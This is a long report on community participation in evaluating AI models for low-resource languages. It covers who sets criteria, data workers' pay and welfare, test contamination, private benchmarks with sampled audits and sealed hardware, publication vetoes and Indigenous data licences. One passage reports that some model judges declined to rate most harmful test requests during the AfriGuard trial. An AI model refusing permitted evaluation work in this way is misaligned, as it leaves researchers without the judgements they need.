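Because knowledge is unevenly distributed, Zhao and colleagues' design would let a newcomer flag a doubtful passage for a more experienced member to review. The newcomer could also search earlier reports to learn what others had noticed. This would save each teacher from checking everything alone, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it could overload the few people with the most cultural knowledge.

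Auditors will also disagree about stories and proverbs without either side being wrong. A tool that averages their scores would hide these disagreements, so the researchers want people to record their reasons and see how others judged similar cases. But some disagreements have a right answer. The researchers warn that treating a false colonial account as just another "perspective" would make the erasure of Hawaiian history seem less serious.

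The strongest argument for a shared local record of problems is that it would help educators even if no developer ever read it. If teachers send their reports to an AI company, the company decides whether to act on them. The educators rarely talked about influencing companies. They wanted to decide whether a lesson plan suited their class, or whether to use AI at all, and a local record would help them do that.

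### Is influence over the criteria control?

Participation means contributing to a decision. Control means being able to make the decision, change it or stop it. The table applies this distinction to the steps of an evaluation:

| Decision | Samiksha pilot | Hawai'i workshops |
|---|---|---|
| What to study | Organisers | Researchers |
| Questions or examples | Health organisations suggested topics; workers wrote the questions | Researchers prepared examples with feedback from educators; participants added their own |
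| What counts as good or bad | Health organisations advised; researchers wrote the criteria | Educators described problems; researchers grouped them |
| Which models to use | Researchers | Researchers |
| Judging the answers | Workers and two model judges | Educators discussed them without scoring |
| Analysis and publication | Researchers | Researchers |
| Deployment | Outside the study | Outside the study |

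Local people had the most freedom in writing questions and judging answers, and the least in choosing the models and publishing the results. The health organisations control the deployment of their own chatbots, but they had that power before Samiksha began.

We can judge how much control local people had by asking what would have happened if they had objected. Hamna and colleagues plan to let organisations review the topics and criteria before future data work starts, which suggests that the five organisations in the pilot did not. A worker could give an answer a low score but could not add a criterion for respecting family circumstances. When workers struggled to judge accuracy, the researchers replaced that criterion, but they chose the new one themselves.

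The educators in Hawai'i had more influence in one respect. Zhao and colleagues had intended to build a general-purpose auditing tool, but dropped the plan after the workshops convinced them that it would harm the community. Most consultations change less than that, but the researchers still made the decision. Two of the nine researchers are Native Hawaiian, though cultural outsiders ran the workshops and analysed the transcripts.

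Samiksha's organisers make a reasonable case for starting with influence rather than full control. The health organisations were willing to help but had time only for a few hour-long conversations, not for writing model answers or applying detailed criteria to hundreds of responses. They also insisted that they could not speak for users, so giving them full control would not have given patients control. Paying native speakers brought in more people, and the method was cheap enough to repeat in 11 languages. The Collective Intelligence Project reports interest from Brazil, Uganda and Sri Lanka, and says that people in Sri Lanka have already run a small version. Samiksha is clearly better than a translated English test.

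Lack of time explains why the organisations did not write the criteria, but it does not explain why they could not approve them, since reading four criteria and objecting to one takes less than an hour. The organisers could offer this review without slowing the project much, and could promise to publish any objection they overruled. Their stated aims are more ambitious, since they held a roundtable on "sovereign" AI evaluation in December 2025, according to the invitation from Karya, Collective Intelligence Project and Microsoft Research India. "Sovereign" may suit a national programme, but the people who advised on Samiksha and did its rating work did not govern the project.

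Letting local organisations make every decision could also create conflicts of interest. Half of the 14 organisations in the larger version already ran chatbots, so they had an interest in criteria that suited their own products. If they could also block publication, users might never hear about bad results. For languages such as Hindi, it seems better for local people to approve the criteria and an independent body to publish the scores than for either side to control both.

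That compromise is less convincing for Hawaiian, because a people with a right to govern its data can reasonably expect to decide about publication too. But the educators disagreed about who should control an auditing tool. Participants in one workshop favoured state education officials, those in another wanted no government involvement, and a third group preferred to let each school decide.

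## Who does the judging, and on what terms?

Paid data workers, who write, translate and rate test material, do most of the judging in low-resource languages. In recent studies, their pay ranged from about 55 cents to $17 an hour. Their terms of work also cover credit, later use of the ratings and the right to refuse distressing material.

### What the work involves

Workers in the Samiksha pilot had to write questions before anyone could judge the answers. They were used to recording, transcribing and translating, and at first they found writing questions hard. Hamna and colleagues report that coordinators tutored them individually and steered them away from questions that were too general or sounded like a textbook.

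Translating existing questions was more familiar work, but it sometimes needed specialist knowledge. One question from a chatbot's English logs was about "the shadow pill", probably Chhaya, an Indian contraceptive whose name means "shadow". A translator who didn't know that would produce nonsense. The researchers paid for 780 translated questions but left them all out of the evaluation, partly because many made little sense outside the original conversation.

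When several people rate the same material, someone has to settle their disagreements. In *ALTO*, Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026) had pairs of female annotators label posts in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili for gender-based abuse. When a pair disagreed, a third, more experienced woman decided. The researchers and annotators also discussed early disagreements, and the researchers rewrote the guidelines as a result.

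AfriGuard, the safety test for ten African languages, relied mainly on majority votes for its labels. If agreement in a language was low, the developers told the annotators so and asked them to check their labels, without saying which ones were in dispute. In the final data, the three Wolof annotators agreed on nearly every request, even when choosing among ten overlapping types of harm. Such high agreement may partly reflect a wish to conform.

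Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) kept every annotator's label in *GENDIS*. They asked three people in each of India, Kenya and Nigeria whether YouTube comments mentioned gender and, if so, whether they did so positively, negatively or neutrally. Annotators reached no majority on the second question for 19% of the Nigerian comments about gender. "Man must hustle", for example, can be praise, a stereotype or a plain description. Publishing only one label per comment would have hidden this disagreement between competent judges.

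### Why are qualified judges scarce?

Anyone who reads Hausa can check whether a model chose option B. An open-ended answer is harder to judge, because the rater has to notice an unnatural phrase, an insulting tone or a small factual mistake. In one post from *ALTO*, the writer says a man shot himself in the foot by taking her for a *go facile*, African French slang for a promiscuous girl. A model trained by Zhang and colleagues flagged the post as abuse, and a rater from Paris might have done the same.

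Developers can build and expand language models faster than communities can supply the annotators, expertise and governance needed to evaluate them. Marivate calls this shortage the "annotation scarcity paradox". It gets worse as models improve, because they produce longer answers on more subjects and each new model needs its own ratings.

If three South Sámi speakers each rated a model's answers to 500 questions, at five minutes per answer, the work would take 125 hours in total, or about one working week per speaker. Comparing ten models would take each speaker ten weeks. South Sámi has some five hundred speakers. The best judges among them are likely to be elders and teachers, who are also needed for classes, schoolbooks and translation, and more funding would not quickly increase their number.

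Marivate's evidence for the paradox comes mostly from Africa. Few African languages have any benchmark, native speakers later corrected errors in FLORES, and some data workers were reportedly underpaid. This evidence shows that testing is limited and the work is often badly paid, but it doesn't measure how many qualified judges exist or how many hours they could spare. Marivate acknowledges the African focus and expects similar patterns in Southeast Asia and the Americas, where institutions differ.

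The paradox also combines a shortage of recruited reviewers with a shortage of speakers, and the two need different solutions. *SEA-NLI*, the test of Southeast Asian cultural knowledge, had eight Thai reviewers for its final version but only one for Filipino, a national language with tens of millions of speakers. The Filipino items received the highest quality score of any country, 4.98 out of 5, but nobody could check whether a second reviewer would have agreed. The researchers could presumably have found more Filipino reviewers with more time or money. South Sámi has so few speakers that recruiting a reviewer might have meant taking a teacher out of a classroom.

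### What judges earn

Studies report pay in ways that are hard to compare. The table converts some recent rates into US dollars per hour, assuming an eight-hour day for the daily rates.

| Study | Reported rate | Approximate hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Hamna and colleagues, India | Rs 20 per rating | $1.32 at ten minutes each, $4.40 at three |
| Koch and colleagues, India | Rs 400 a day | $0.55 |
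| Koch and colleagues, Nigeria | 11,775 naira a day | $1.08 |
| Koch and colleagues, Kenya | 1,360 to 1,808 shillings a day | $1.31 to $1.74 |
| Chomphooyod and colleagues, Southeast Asia | $17 an hour | $17 |

Samiksha paid a piece rate, so hourly earnings depended on speed. A worker who needed three minutes per rating would earn Rs 400 an hour, and one who needed ten would earn Rs 120. Hamna and colleagues don't report how long a rating took. Three minutes seems optimistic, because workers had to read a health question and an answer, then record a spoken explanation of each choice. A piece rate also favours workers who judge quickly, because careful ratings pay no more than hasty ones.

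Workers earned Rs 10 for each question they wrote. Each wrote about 54, earning roughly Rs 540, or $6. The advisers from health organisations received nothing, although the researchers plan to pay such organisations in future.

The daily rates in *GENDIS* followed the pay scales of the institution that hired the annotators. Kenyan annotators therefore earned at least twice as much as Indian ones for labelling the same number of comments. Koch and colleagues report that each person spent 10 to 12 hours on 3,200 comments, which is one comment every 11 to 14 seconds. If this is right, an Indian annotator earned about $6 for the whole job, and all the annotators had little time to think about ambiguous comments such as "man must hustle".

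Whether these rates are low depends on the local minimum wage. TIME equates $5 an hour with about 20 times the Indian minimum, which implies a minimum of $2 for an eight-hour day. The *GENDIS* rate in India is about twice that. But Indian states set their own minimums, and Delhi's was about Rs 710 a day for unskilled work in 2025. The Indian annotators, who were all university students or graduates, earned Rs 400. Nigeria's national minimum, set in 2024, was 70,000 naira a month, or about 3,200 per working day, and the annotators there earned more than three times that.

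The reviewers for *SEA-NLI*, most of them students at local universities, earned $17 an hour, far more than any of these annotators. Chomphooyod and colleagues describe this rate as above the usual market rate, and it shows that at least some research budgets can pay judges well. To be selected, reviewers had to score above 80% on a test of 12 multiple-choice questions and three writing tasks.

### Does Karya offer a better model?

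Karya, the organisation that recruited the Samiksha workers, was founded as an alternative to cheap data labour. TIME reports that Karya pays workers at least $5 an hour, and pays them again whenever a company licenses their data to build a new AI system. Karya says that workers own their data and earn royalties whenever it is used.

Samiksha's piece rates do not guarantee that hourly minimum. NDTV reported in February 2026 that Karya pays about Rs 455 an hour for reading sentences aloud. To earn that much from Samiksha, a worker would have to finish a rating every 2 minutes and 38 seconds, or write a new health question every 79 seconds. Even at Rs 120 an hour, the work would pay more than Delhi's minimum wage, but only about a quarter of Karya's advertised rate.

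The amount of work available matters as much as the rate. By July 2026, Karya had paid $4.42 million in wages and registered more than 200,000 workers. That averages about $22 per worker since Karya began, or less than five hours' work at $5 an hour. Many registered workers may have done little or nothing, and Karya describes the income as supplementary. It also reports that its top 1% of earners differ from the others in their continuous access to work, not in their education.

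Karya estimates that it raised workers' annual income by an average of 25.8% in its last financial year, based on what workers said they earned before. This figure is hard to interpret because Karya also reports that 72% of workers previously had no income of their own, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. For these workers, most of whom are women, even a small income may matter a great deal. One pharmacist had earned $722, which helped support her family while her husband was out of work.

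Karya's July 2026 figures list wages but no royalties, so it is unclear how much workers have received in repeat payments. Royalties also conflict with open data, because a dataset that anyone can use for free earns no licence fees to share. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) describes Project Vaani, a speech collection with nearly 48,000 contributors that was due for open release. Open release benefits the public, including the contributors, but a promise of royalties on such data would be worth very little.

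Karya has worked with more than 400 speakers of Bhili, the language of the Bhil, one of India's Adivasi (tribal) peoples. As with Meta's paid recordings, royalties for individual speakers would not settle the people's collective claim.

### Credit and later use

Crediting annotators takes a research team almost no effort. Azime and colleagues name all 30 AfriGuard annotators in their acknowledgements. Hamna and colleagues name the five health organisations but thank the participating community members as a group. Papers rarely list annotators as authors for their ratings alone. The case for authorship is stronger for people who write the questions or change the criteria, since they help to design the test.

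Some workers may prefer to stay anonymous. Koch and colleagues describe their annotators only as country teams because, with three people per country, their ages and occupations could identify them. Someone who has labelled misogynistic comments may have good reason to avoid attention. The simplest solution is to offer credit and let each worker decide.

More money is at stake in later uses of the ratings. Samiksha's workers compared pairs of answers, and developers train models on comparisons like these. The workers' spoken explanations are also samples of natural speech in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. A company could therefore use an evaluation as training data without asking anyone to do more work.

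Researchers already train models on annotators' labels. Azime and colleagues trained models to detect harmful requests on part of AfriGuard, and Koch and colleagues trained classifiers on the *GENDIS* labels. Both projects had a public purpose, but workers could also end up training the software that replaces them. Consent to "an evaluation" does not clearly cover training, so a fair contract would state whether it is allowed, who may do it and whether workers are paid more for it.

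### Distressing material and the right to stop

Some judging requires people to read abuse, threats or sexual content in their own language. Azime and colleagues warned their annotators about this, gave them safety training and extra time, and offered optional breaks and support. They also used an AI model to write the harmful requests, partly so that people would see less of this material. Zhang and colleagues did not let annotators start until a content-moderation researcher had trained them to recognise trauma and limit its effects.

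A right to take breaks is worth more to workers paid by the day than to those paid by the item, who usually lose the payment for any disturbing item they skip. Samiksha's question writers could skip topics such as reproductive health, but a worker who needs the money may not feel free to do so. Paying for skipped items, at least up to a limit, would make it easier for workers to use their right to stop.

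Commercial data workers often have weaker protections than those in research projects. TIME reported in 2023 that some Kenyans working on ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour and said the material they handled had traumatised them. Their employer, Sama, had marketed itself as an ethical company. In the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Joan Kinyua of Kenya's Data Labelers Association describes people who worked for a full month without pay and had nobody to report it to. Kinyua adds that discussions of platform work usually focus on drivers and couriers and leave out data labellers.

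Data workers outside Kenya also face poor terms. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 outside suppliers of data work. The research project Fairwork had assessed four of these suppliers and scored each below 5 out of 10. Two of the four guaranteed the minimum wage, and none guaranteed a living wage. Appen, one of the suppliers, told Silva that it has since introduced rates that meet local minimum wages.

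This evidence is limited because much of it is testimony, four companies are a small sample, and many of the workers label images or moderate content instead of testing models in low-resource languages. But Silva also describes a problem that could affect any of them. American workers for Appen who were training Google's AI won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. A year later, Google ended its contract with Appen, which had provided about 30% of Appen's revenue. Google said it wanted to be more efficient, and nothing proves that the pay rise was the reason. But a supplier that depends so heavily on one client would struggle to promise its workers stable terms.

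### Can a test need fewer human ratings?

Researchers have several ways to save ratings. One is to choose the most informative questions. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A question provides the most information when P, the model's chance of answering correctly, is near 50%. That information equals a² × P × (1 − P), so if a is the same, one question with a 50% chance of success provides about as much as five with a 95% chance. A team could drop most of the easy questions and still rank the models well.

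Marivate points out that researchers first need enough ratings to estimate a and b, and the smallest languages don't have enough. The method can also remove questions that matter. If every current model correctly tells a pregnant woman with heavy bleeding to go to hospital, that question is useless for ranking them, but a clinic would still want to ask it of the next model.

Active learning also reduces the work by having a model pick the next items for people to label, usually those for which its predictions are least certain. Zhang and colleagues used it to select 3,022 posts from about 19,000, which cut the cost and the annotators' exposure to abuse. But a sample selected this way doesn't resemble ordinary online content. Abuse made up about 43% of the *ALTO* test data and 7% of a set of older datasets. On a 0-to-1 score that penalizes missed abuse and false alarms, existing detectors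 averaged 0.68 on *ALTO* and 0.20 on the older data. A platform that relied on the *ALTO* score would get far more false alarms than it expected.

Model judges save the most labour, but their scores matched human ratings poorly in the Samiksha pilot. Some also fail to judge harmful material, which people would most like to avoid reading. In a trial for AfriGuard, Claude Fable 5 failed to return a judgement on 63% of harmful requests in English and 71% in African languages. The figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash were 5% and 36%. GPT-5.6 Sol judged nearly all of them, which is why Azime and colleagues chose it. A team that cannot use such a judge needs people to judge these items instead.

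Researchers can also train a small local classifier on human labels to act as the judge. In *GENDIS*, such classifiers did about as well as the strongest general models at a much lower cost, but they worked less well in other countries, so each country would still need some labels from its own people.

Volunteers cost less than paid workers, but somebody still has to recruit them and check their work. Aya, a project to build training data in 65 languages, attracted contributors from more than 100 countries. Marivate warns that volunteers in such projects tire and drop out, and that emigrants and people with good internet access may be overrepresented. When Zhang and colleagues asked the public to send in abusive posts, participation varied so much between regions that they had to search social media for more. Unpaid work is easier to justify if the community will own the result than if a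 company will sell it.

For a very small language, the most sensible way to reduce the work may be to test less. Marivate recommends building one carefully checked, community-owned dataset that serves a specific local need, instead of collecting huge amounts of unchecked text to appear on a global ranking. In a few days, three South Sámi teachers could test one model for one purpose, such as helping pupils with spelling. They would learn nothing about its medical advice, so nobody should use their result to claim that the advice is safe.

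## Who should hold the test questions and the results?

Te Hiku Media does not let outsiders download Te Taumata, its test of Māori speech recognition. NeurIPS, the AI conference that accepted Te Hiku Media's paper in 2024, asks authors whether other researchers could reproduce their work. Duncan and colleagues answered yes because they had described how they made the test, but they declined to share the test itself in order to "protect the sovereignty of the language community".

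Te Hiku can control who uses the elders' voices only if it keeps the recordings private, but then no one else can check the scores it reports.

### Can a private test be good science?

Te Hiku could find the mistakes in FLEURS because FLEURS is public. Nobody outside Te Hiku can check Te Taumata in the same way, and a rival developer can't find out whether its model lost points for mishearing an elder or for writing a number as a word.

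The NeurIPS guidelines allow access to be limited, for example to registered users, as long as other researchers have some way to verify the results. Te Hiku may offer such access informally, since Duncan and colleagues write that people working on Māori speech recognition contact them to share tools and benchmarks. They don't say who may apply, what an applicant would see or whether a critic could publish their findings.

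An outsider can check a private test by reading only a small part of it. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, propose that an auditor pick 100 items at random and that the owner reveal only those. Suppose that no more than 95% of all the items are good. The chance that all 100 pass is then at most:

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006

An auditor who finds no faults can be fairly confident that more than 95% of the test is sound. Te Taumata has 4,588 different sentences, so the auditor would see about 2% of them. The owner of a 200-item test would have to reveal half the items for the same assurance, but might settle for revealing 44, which is enough to show that about 90% are sound, with a 1% risk of error.

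A dishonest owner could show the auditor good items and score models on bad ones. To prevent this, Rajore and colleagues suggest that the owner give the auditor a cryptographic commitment for each item before the audit. A commitment is like a locked box: nobody can read the item without a key, and the owner can no longer change it. The auditor chooses which commitments to open, and the real test must use the same set of items.

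This calculation holds only if the auditor recognises bad items. The FLORES reviewers also read a sample, and they approved Hausa translations, hundreds of which volunteers later corrected. An auditor for Te Taumata would need to be a fluent speaker, preferably from another region and with no stake in Te Hiku's products. One audit may not be enough. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic tests, recommends that native speakers write and vet the items and that scrutiny continue after release.

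### How published questions leak

A published test becomes less useful once its questions get into training data, because a model can then score well by remembering the answers. Developers sometimes train models on test questions openly. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) notes that the makers of Bloomz, a multilingual model, explicitly trained it on one such test, FLORES.

Leaks can also happen by accident. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) describes a search for the openings of FLORES sentences in training data for 208 languages. The researchers found no matches in 72% of the languages but 7,155 in Samoan, so they left Samoan out of their study. Leaks are probably more common in other training data, because the people who compiled this collection had tried to exclude FLORES.

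New questions can show whether a model has adapted too closely to an old test. *Cultivar* (2026) compares scores on FLORES with scores on new, localised versions of its sentences. On a 100-point scale, two models scored more than 8 points lower on the new versions, while the other models' scores changed by less than 2. The researchers found no direct evidence that the two had memorised the text, so they may instead handle unfamiliar local content poorly, which would be nearly as bad for a clinic or school.

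Researchers also leak questions when they test a model through a company's website or programming interface. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey which found that researchers may have passed test data to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 this way in 42% of the papers reviewed, about 4.7 million items in total. The survey established that the terms of access allowed OpenAI to use the data, but it did not establish whether OpenAI had done so.

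Keeping a translated test private does not fully prevent contamination if the English original is public. A model may have learnt the answer in English and be able to give it in Hausa. A community that wants an uncontaminated test needs to write its own questions.

### How can the model meet the test?

Many of the strongest models run only on their makers' servers, so a community that wants to test one has to send it the questions, which the maker can then read. To keep the questions to itself, the community would need a copy of the model, but companies rarely hand over models that were so expensive to build. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no outside tester who has received a leading company's model so that a benchmark could stay secret.

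The table compares four ways around this problem.

| Arrangement | Who could cheat | How others might notice |
|---|---|---|
| The community runs a downloadable model itself | Its testers could misreport scores or pick questions that suit their own product | An auditor checks a sample and repeats the test |
| The maker runs the model and promises not to keep the questions | The maker could train on them, or answer with a better model than it sells | Later versions improve more on these questions than on similar ones the community held back |
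| A trusted third party receives both the model and the questions | It could leak either one, or favour whoever pays it | Each side repeats part of the test, though a leak may stay hidden |
| The community writes new questions for each test | The maker could train on the old ones; the community could make the new ones easier or harder | An older model that has not changed scores differently on the new set |

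Running a downloadable model locally is the simplest option, and Te Hiku appears to have chosen it. Its results on Te Taumata cover versions of Whisper and MMS that anyone can download. The version of Whisper that OpenAI hosts appears only in the results for FLEURS, which was already public. Duncan and colleagues don't explain why, but this would be consistent with refusing to send elders' recordings to OpenAI. The drawback of testing locally is that a community can't learn much about the models most people use if those models can't be downloaded.

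A contract gives access to these models, but it is hard to enforce. Trask and colleagues point out that questions may end up in training data by accident even if a company has promised to keep no record of them. A community could send half its questions, hold back the other half, and later compare the model's scores on the two. With 200 questions in each half, only a gap of about 10 percentage points or more would clearly stand out from chance, so a small leak would go unnoticed. Checking whether the company used its ordinary model is also awkward, because the tester would have to send some questions through an ordinary account, without the contract's protection.

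A third party works if both sides trust it. They need less trust if they use sealed hardware, a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory and issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides check the fingerprint before they send anything. The model and the questions are then loaded onto the machine, which outputs the agreed results and shuts down. The company that owns the computer would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to spy on the questions.

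Trask and colleagues, half of whom work at Google, tried this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and safety questions that no model had seen before. It was the first such test of a company's closed model on another organisation's private questions, and the result is promising. However, Google made the model, owned the computer and ran the service that verified the fingerprint, and the outside testers accepted that they could not inspect all the code. A community would therefore still have had to trust Google in this trial, although another company could host the machine in future.

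The extra computing was minor. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review, which Google can handle more easily than a tribal radio station. Purely cryptographic methods don't require trusting a chip, but they are slow. In a trial by Rajore and colleagues, sealed hardware added less than 2% to the running time of a Hindi model. The cryptographic method took about 12 seconds per item, or 17 hours for 5,010 items, and the two computers exchanged about 76 terabytes of data.

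Secrecy is less important if the community writes new questions for each test, because a company gains little by training on questions that won't be used again. At Samiksha's rate of Rs 10 per question, 200 new health questions in Hindi would cost about $22, before checking and rating. The same work in South Sámi would take up the time of a few teachers. Te Hiku couldn't renew its most important sub-test this way, because that sub-test needs speakers born before 1930.

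Using new questions for each test also protects only the score, because the company still receives new sentences or recordings each time. In an Indigenous language, these are Indigenous data. A Hausa health project may not mind if the questions contain nothing private. For a people that objects to the company having any of its language data, local testing or sealed hardware is the better choice, even if it means testing fewer models.

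### What can an outsider learn from a score?

Suppose a community publishes only that a model answered 60% of 200 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of those people might ask, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.07

The model would therefore probably get between 53% and 67% right on a much larger set of similar questions. Another model that scored 64% may be no better. The margin of error accounts only for chance, not for bad reference answers or a poor choice of topics.

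The score also doesn't show which 80 answers were wrong. They could all contain an odd but harmless spelling, or all recommend the wrong dose of a medicine. The community could publish a breakdown by type of error without revealing any questions. But if only 20 of the 200 questions were about emergencies, a 60% score on those 20 would have a margin of error of about 21 points.

Outsiders also need to know how many versions the developer tried. Trask and colleagues cite a leading company that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and published the best result. If 27 versions each had a 60% chance of getting any question right, the highest score on a 200-item test would average about 67% by luck alone. Keeping the test private doesn't prevent developers from picking their best result this way, so the test's owner should limit the number of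 attempts or publish all the scores.

Te Hiku told NeurIPS that its paper on Te Taumata contained no experiments that needed margins of error. This is hard to accept because the paper compares the error rates of several systems. Te Hiku could add the margins without releasing any recordings.

### Who sees, interprets and publishes the results?

Most rules about this come from research and government programmes, not from AI. Template agreements based on OCAP, the First Nations data principles, give the community the results first and forbid anyone to release them without every partner's approval. If the partners disagree about what the results mean, one version lets the dissenting partner publish its own interpretation with the main report, while a stricter version blocks publication. Six Nations of the Grand River, a First Nation in Ontario, requires researchers to get approval before they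 collect data and again before they publish.

Canada's national research ethics policy, *TCPS 2 (2022)*, gives communities less power by default. It tells researchers to let community representatives in collaborative projects help interpret the data and review the findings before publication. If the two sides can't agree, the researchers should report the disagreement or let the community state its view. The policy explicitly does not give communities a right to block publication. However, it allows a research agreement to limit the release of results, so a community can negotiate for a stronger right before the work starts.

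Australian guidance varies as well. The Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, wrote the *Indigenous Evaluation Strategy* in 2020 for agencies whose programmes affect Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. The strategy tells agencies to negotiate early who will own the results and how they will be communicated, and to publish their reports. If a report contains culturally sensitive material, the agency can publish a summary instead. The Australian Indigenous Governance Institute (AIGI), which advises Indigenous organisations, favours more community control. Its *Approaches to Indigenous M&E* recommends that Indigenous groups approve the methods, the interpretation and the final report. AIGI's *Phases of evaluation* includes a question for planners about how the community will decide what to make public or keep private.

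| Source of the rule | Community's role in interpretation | Can the community stop publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Template agreements based on OCAP | Full partner | Yes, if the agreement requires everyone's approval |
| *TCPS 2 (2022)* | Reviews findings and can state its own view | Not by default, but an agreement may limit release |
| *Indigenous Evaluation Strategy* | Takes part, as a partner or leader where possible | No, but sensitive details can stay private |
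| AIGI | Approves the interpretation | Yes, because it approves the final report |

None of these rules would stop a company from testing its own product and advertising the score. Even a Canadian university may not have to consult anyone if it uses a public benchmark, because *TCPS 2 (2022)* does not require community engagement for research that relies only on public information, though it suggests that researchers seek cultural advice.

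Holding the questions therefore gives a community influence over the results. It can refuse to test a model unless the company accepts its terms. For example, the company might have to name the task, dialect, model version and date whenever it quotes the score, and stop using the score when it replaces the model. A company that refused these terms could still advertise "support" for the language based on a public test such as FLEURS. But a school that knew about the community's test could reasonably ask why the company had not taken it.

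Published cases of a community reviewing an outside team's AI results before release are hard to find. Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026) came fairly close in *IKTRACE*. They worked with Inuit partners for almost two years on a list of categories for describing Indigenous knowledge, then used language software to find such knowledge in 417 public documents about the Canadian Arctic. But academics who work closely with Indigenous communities checked the output. In one check, two professors and a doctoral student judged 105 passages, partly on how useful they would be to communities. The communities themselves have yet to validate the results, which are already public.

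Te Hiku's language specialists review results before anyone outside sees them, and they once held back a recogniser with a better score. But they were reviewing their own organisation's product, so this doesn't show how an outside company or university would respond to a community's objection.

### Should a community be able to veto bad news?

Communities have good reasons to want a veto. Researchers have often described Indigenous peoples mainly in terms of what they lack, and readers may take a model's low score as a sign that the language is too difficult or not worth supporting. A list of the model's mistakes may also reveal restricted knowledge or identify a speaker in a small community. Outsiders who know they need approval are also more likely to ask for advice while they can still change the test.

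But a veto can also keep bad news from the community's own members. The *Indigenous Evaluation Strategy* quotes the view that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities have a right to know how programmes affect them. Suppose a tribal council has signed a contract for a health chatbot, and a test finds that it gives dangerous advice in the local language. The council might want to withhold the result to avoid embarrassment or protect its funding, and the developer would be equally happy to do so. The patients, who have the most to lose, would have no part in the decision.

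A community therefore has a much stronger case for a veto over the questions, recordings and cultural explanations than over the finding that a product is unsafe. It should be able to keep those materials private indefinitely. For the safety finding, it seems fair to give the community a fixed period, such as 30 days, to review the results before publication, correct mistakes and add its own interpretation. If people are already using the product and could be seriously hurt, the testers should warn them at once, without revealing protected material.

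A veto does less harm if nobody outside the community relies on the system. A people that tests a prototype for its own use and then abandons it does not owe the public a report. But when Te Hiku advertises its recogniser to other Māori organisations, they have a fair claim to an independent check of the scores, though not to copies of the elders' recordings.

No equivalent people can claim a veto for Hausa. A health ministry that tests a Hausa chatbot should normally publish the results, including bad ones, but keep unused questions secret and protect the women whose questions it collected. If the ministry has already promised voters that the chatbot works, it would be better for an independent university or public body to hold the test.

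## Can a data licence keep control with the community?

A licence permits something that would otherwise be unlawful. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) quotes an English judgment from the 1670s that a licence "only makes an action lawful, which without it had been unlawful". A community can therefore use a licence to impose conditions on a company only if the company would break the law by using the recordings without one.

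Communities and their lawyers have devised several alternatives to ordinary open licences. Te Hiku Media's Kaitiakitanga Licence and Local Contexts' Traditional Knowledge Labels are based on the authority of Indigenous peoples. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) and the Esethu licence are for African data. Their first datasets are in Dholuo and isiXhosa, whose millions of speakers are not Indigenous peoples in the UN Declaration's sense. The argument for both licences is mainly about economic inequality.

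### What does an ordinary open licence permit?

According to *Licensing Open Data in Developing Countries* (2015), data are legally open if they are in the public domain or under a licence with minimal restrictions. Creative Commons, a US nonprofit, publishes the best-known licences of this kind. Under its Attribution licence, CC BY, anyone may copy, change and sell the material if they credit the source when they share it. Under CC0, the owner also gives up the right to be credited.

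CC BY allows testing as well as training. A company that tests a product on its own computers doesn't share the recordings, so it doesn't have to credit the speakers.

The permission is also irrevocable. A community can take its recordings off a website, but people who already have copies may keep using and sharing them under the same terms. This protects a researcher who spends years building a dictionary from the data. But a community that chose CC BY in 2015 can't add a condition about AI now.

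A publisher can leave some material out of an open licence from the start. Wikimedia Aotearoa New Zealand's *Website terms and conditions* put most of the site under CC BY but exclude anything that contains *mātauranga Māori* (Māori knowledge).

### Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga Licence

Te Hiku Media has written several versions of its *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence for different tools. The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the interface that lets other people's software use Te Hiku's speech recognition. Under this licence, Te Hiku remains the guardian of the tools and gives access to people whose intentions fit Māori customs and values. People who send in data remain the guardians of that data and decide whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service.

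Applicants must also sign a legally binding agreement, as Kukutai (2024) reports in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*. It prohibits using the interface for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, building Māori text or speech collections, or anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty principles. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, for a transcription tool, also bars people from using the tool to build Māori language models.

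The uses that Kukutai lists don't include testing. A company could probably compare its recogniser with Te Hiku's on a few recordings, unless Te Hiku objected on principle. If the company saved Te Hiku's transcripts as reference answers for a larger test, it would be building a Māori collection and breaking the agreement.

The licence has no fixed fee and no list of favoured countries. Te Hiku calls it a "living license" that will change as necessary. This lets Te Hiku respond to uses nobody foresaw, but a company can't be sure in advance what the licence will allow. A judge in California would also struggle to decide whether a product test fits Māori customs. The signed list of forbidden uses would be easier to enforce.

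Learners who use Rongo, Te Hiku's pronunciation app, can keep their recordings on their phones. If they choose to share them, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of the recordings and of the scores its model gave them. It may use both to improve its models, as long as the purpose is consistent with its values and with reviving the language. The licence therefore protects Te Hiku's control, which is different from each speaker's control over their own voice.

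Other organisations need Te Hiku's approval to use the licence itself. A New Zealand government team obtained this approval for material based on Māori knowledge, as Service Innovation Lab's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* explains. The team puts the licence wording inside its images, reports and videos so that people who copy them don't accidentally leave out the conditions. Communities elsewhere can write their own version using a guide that Te Hiku recommends.

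### The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License

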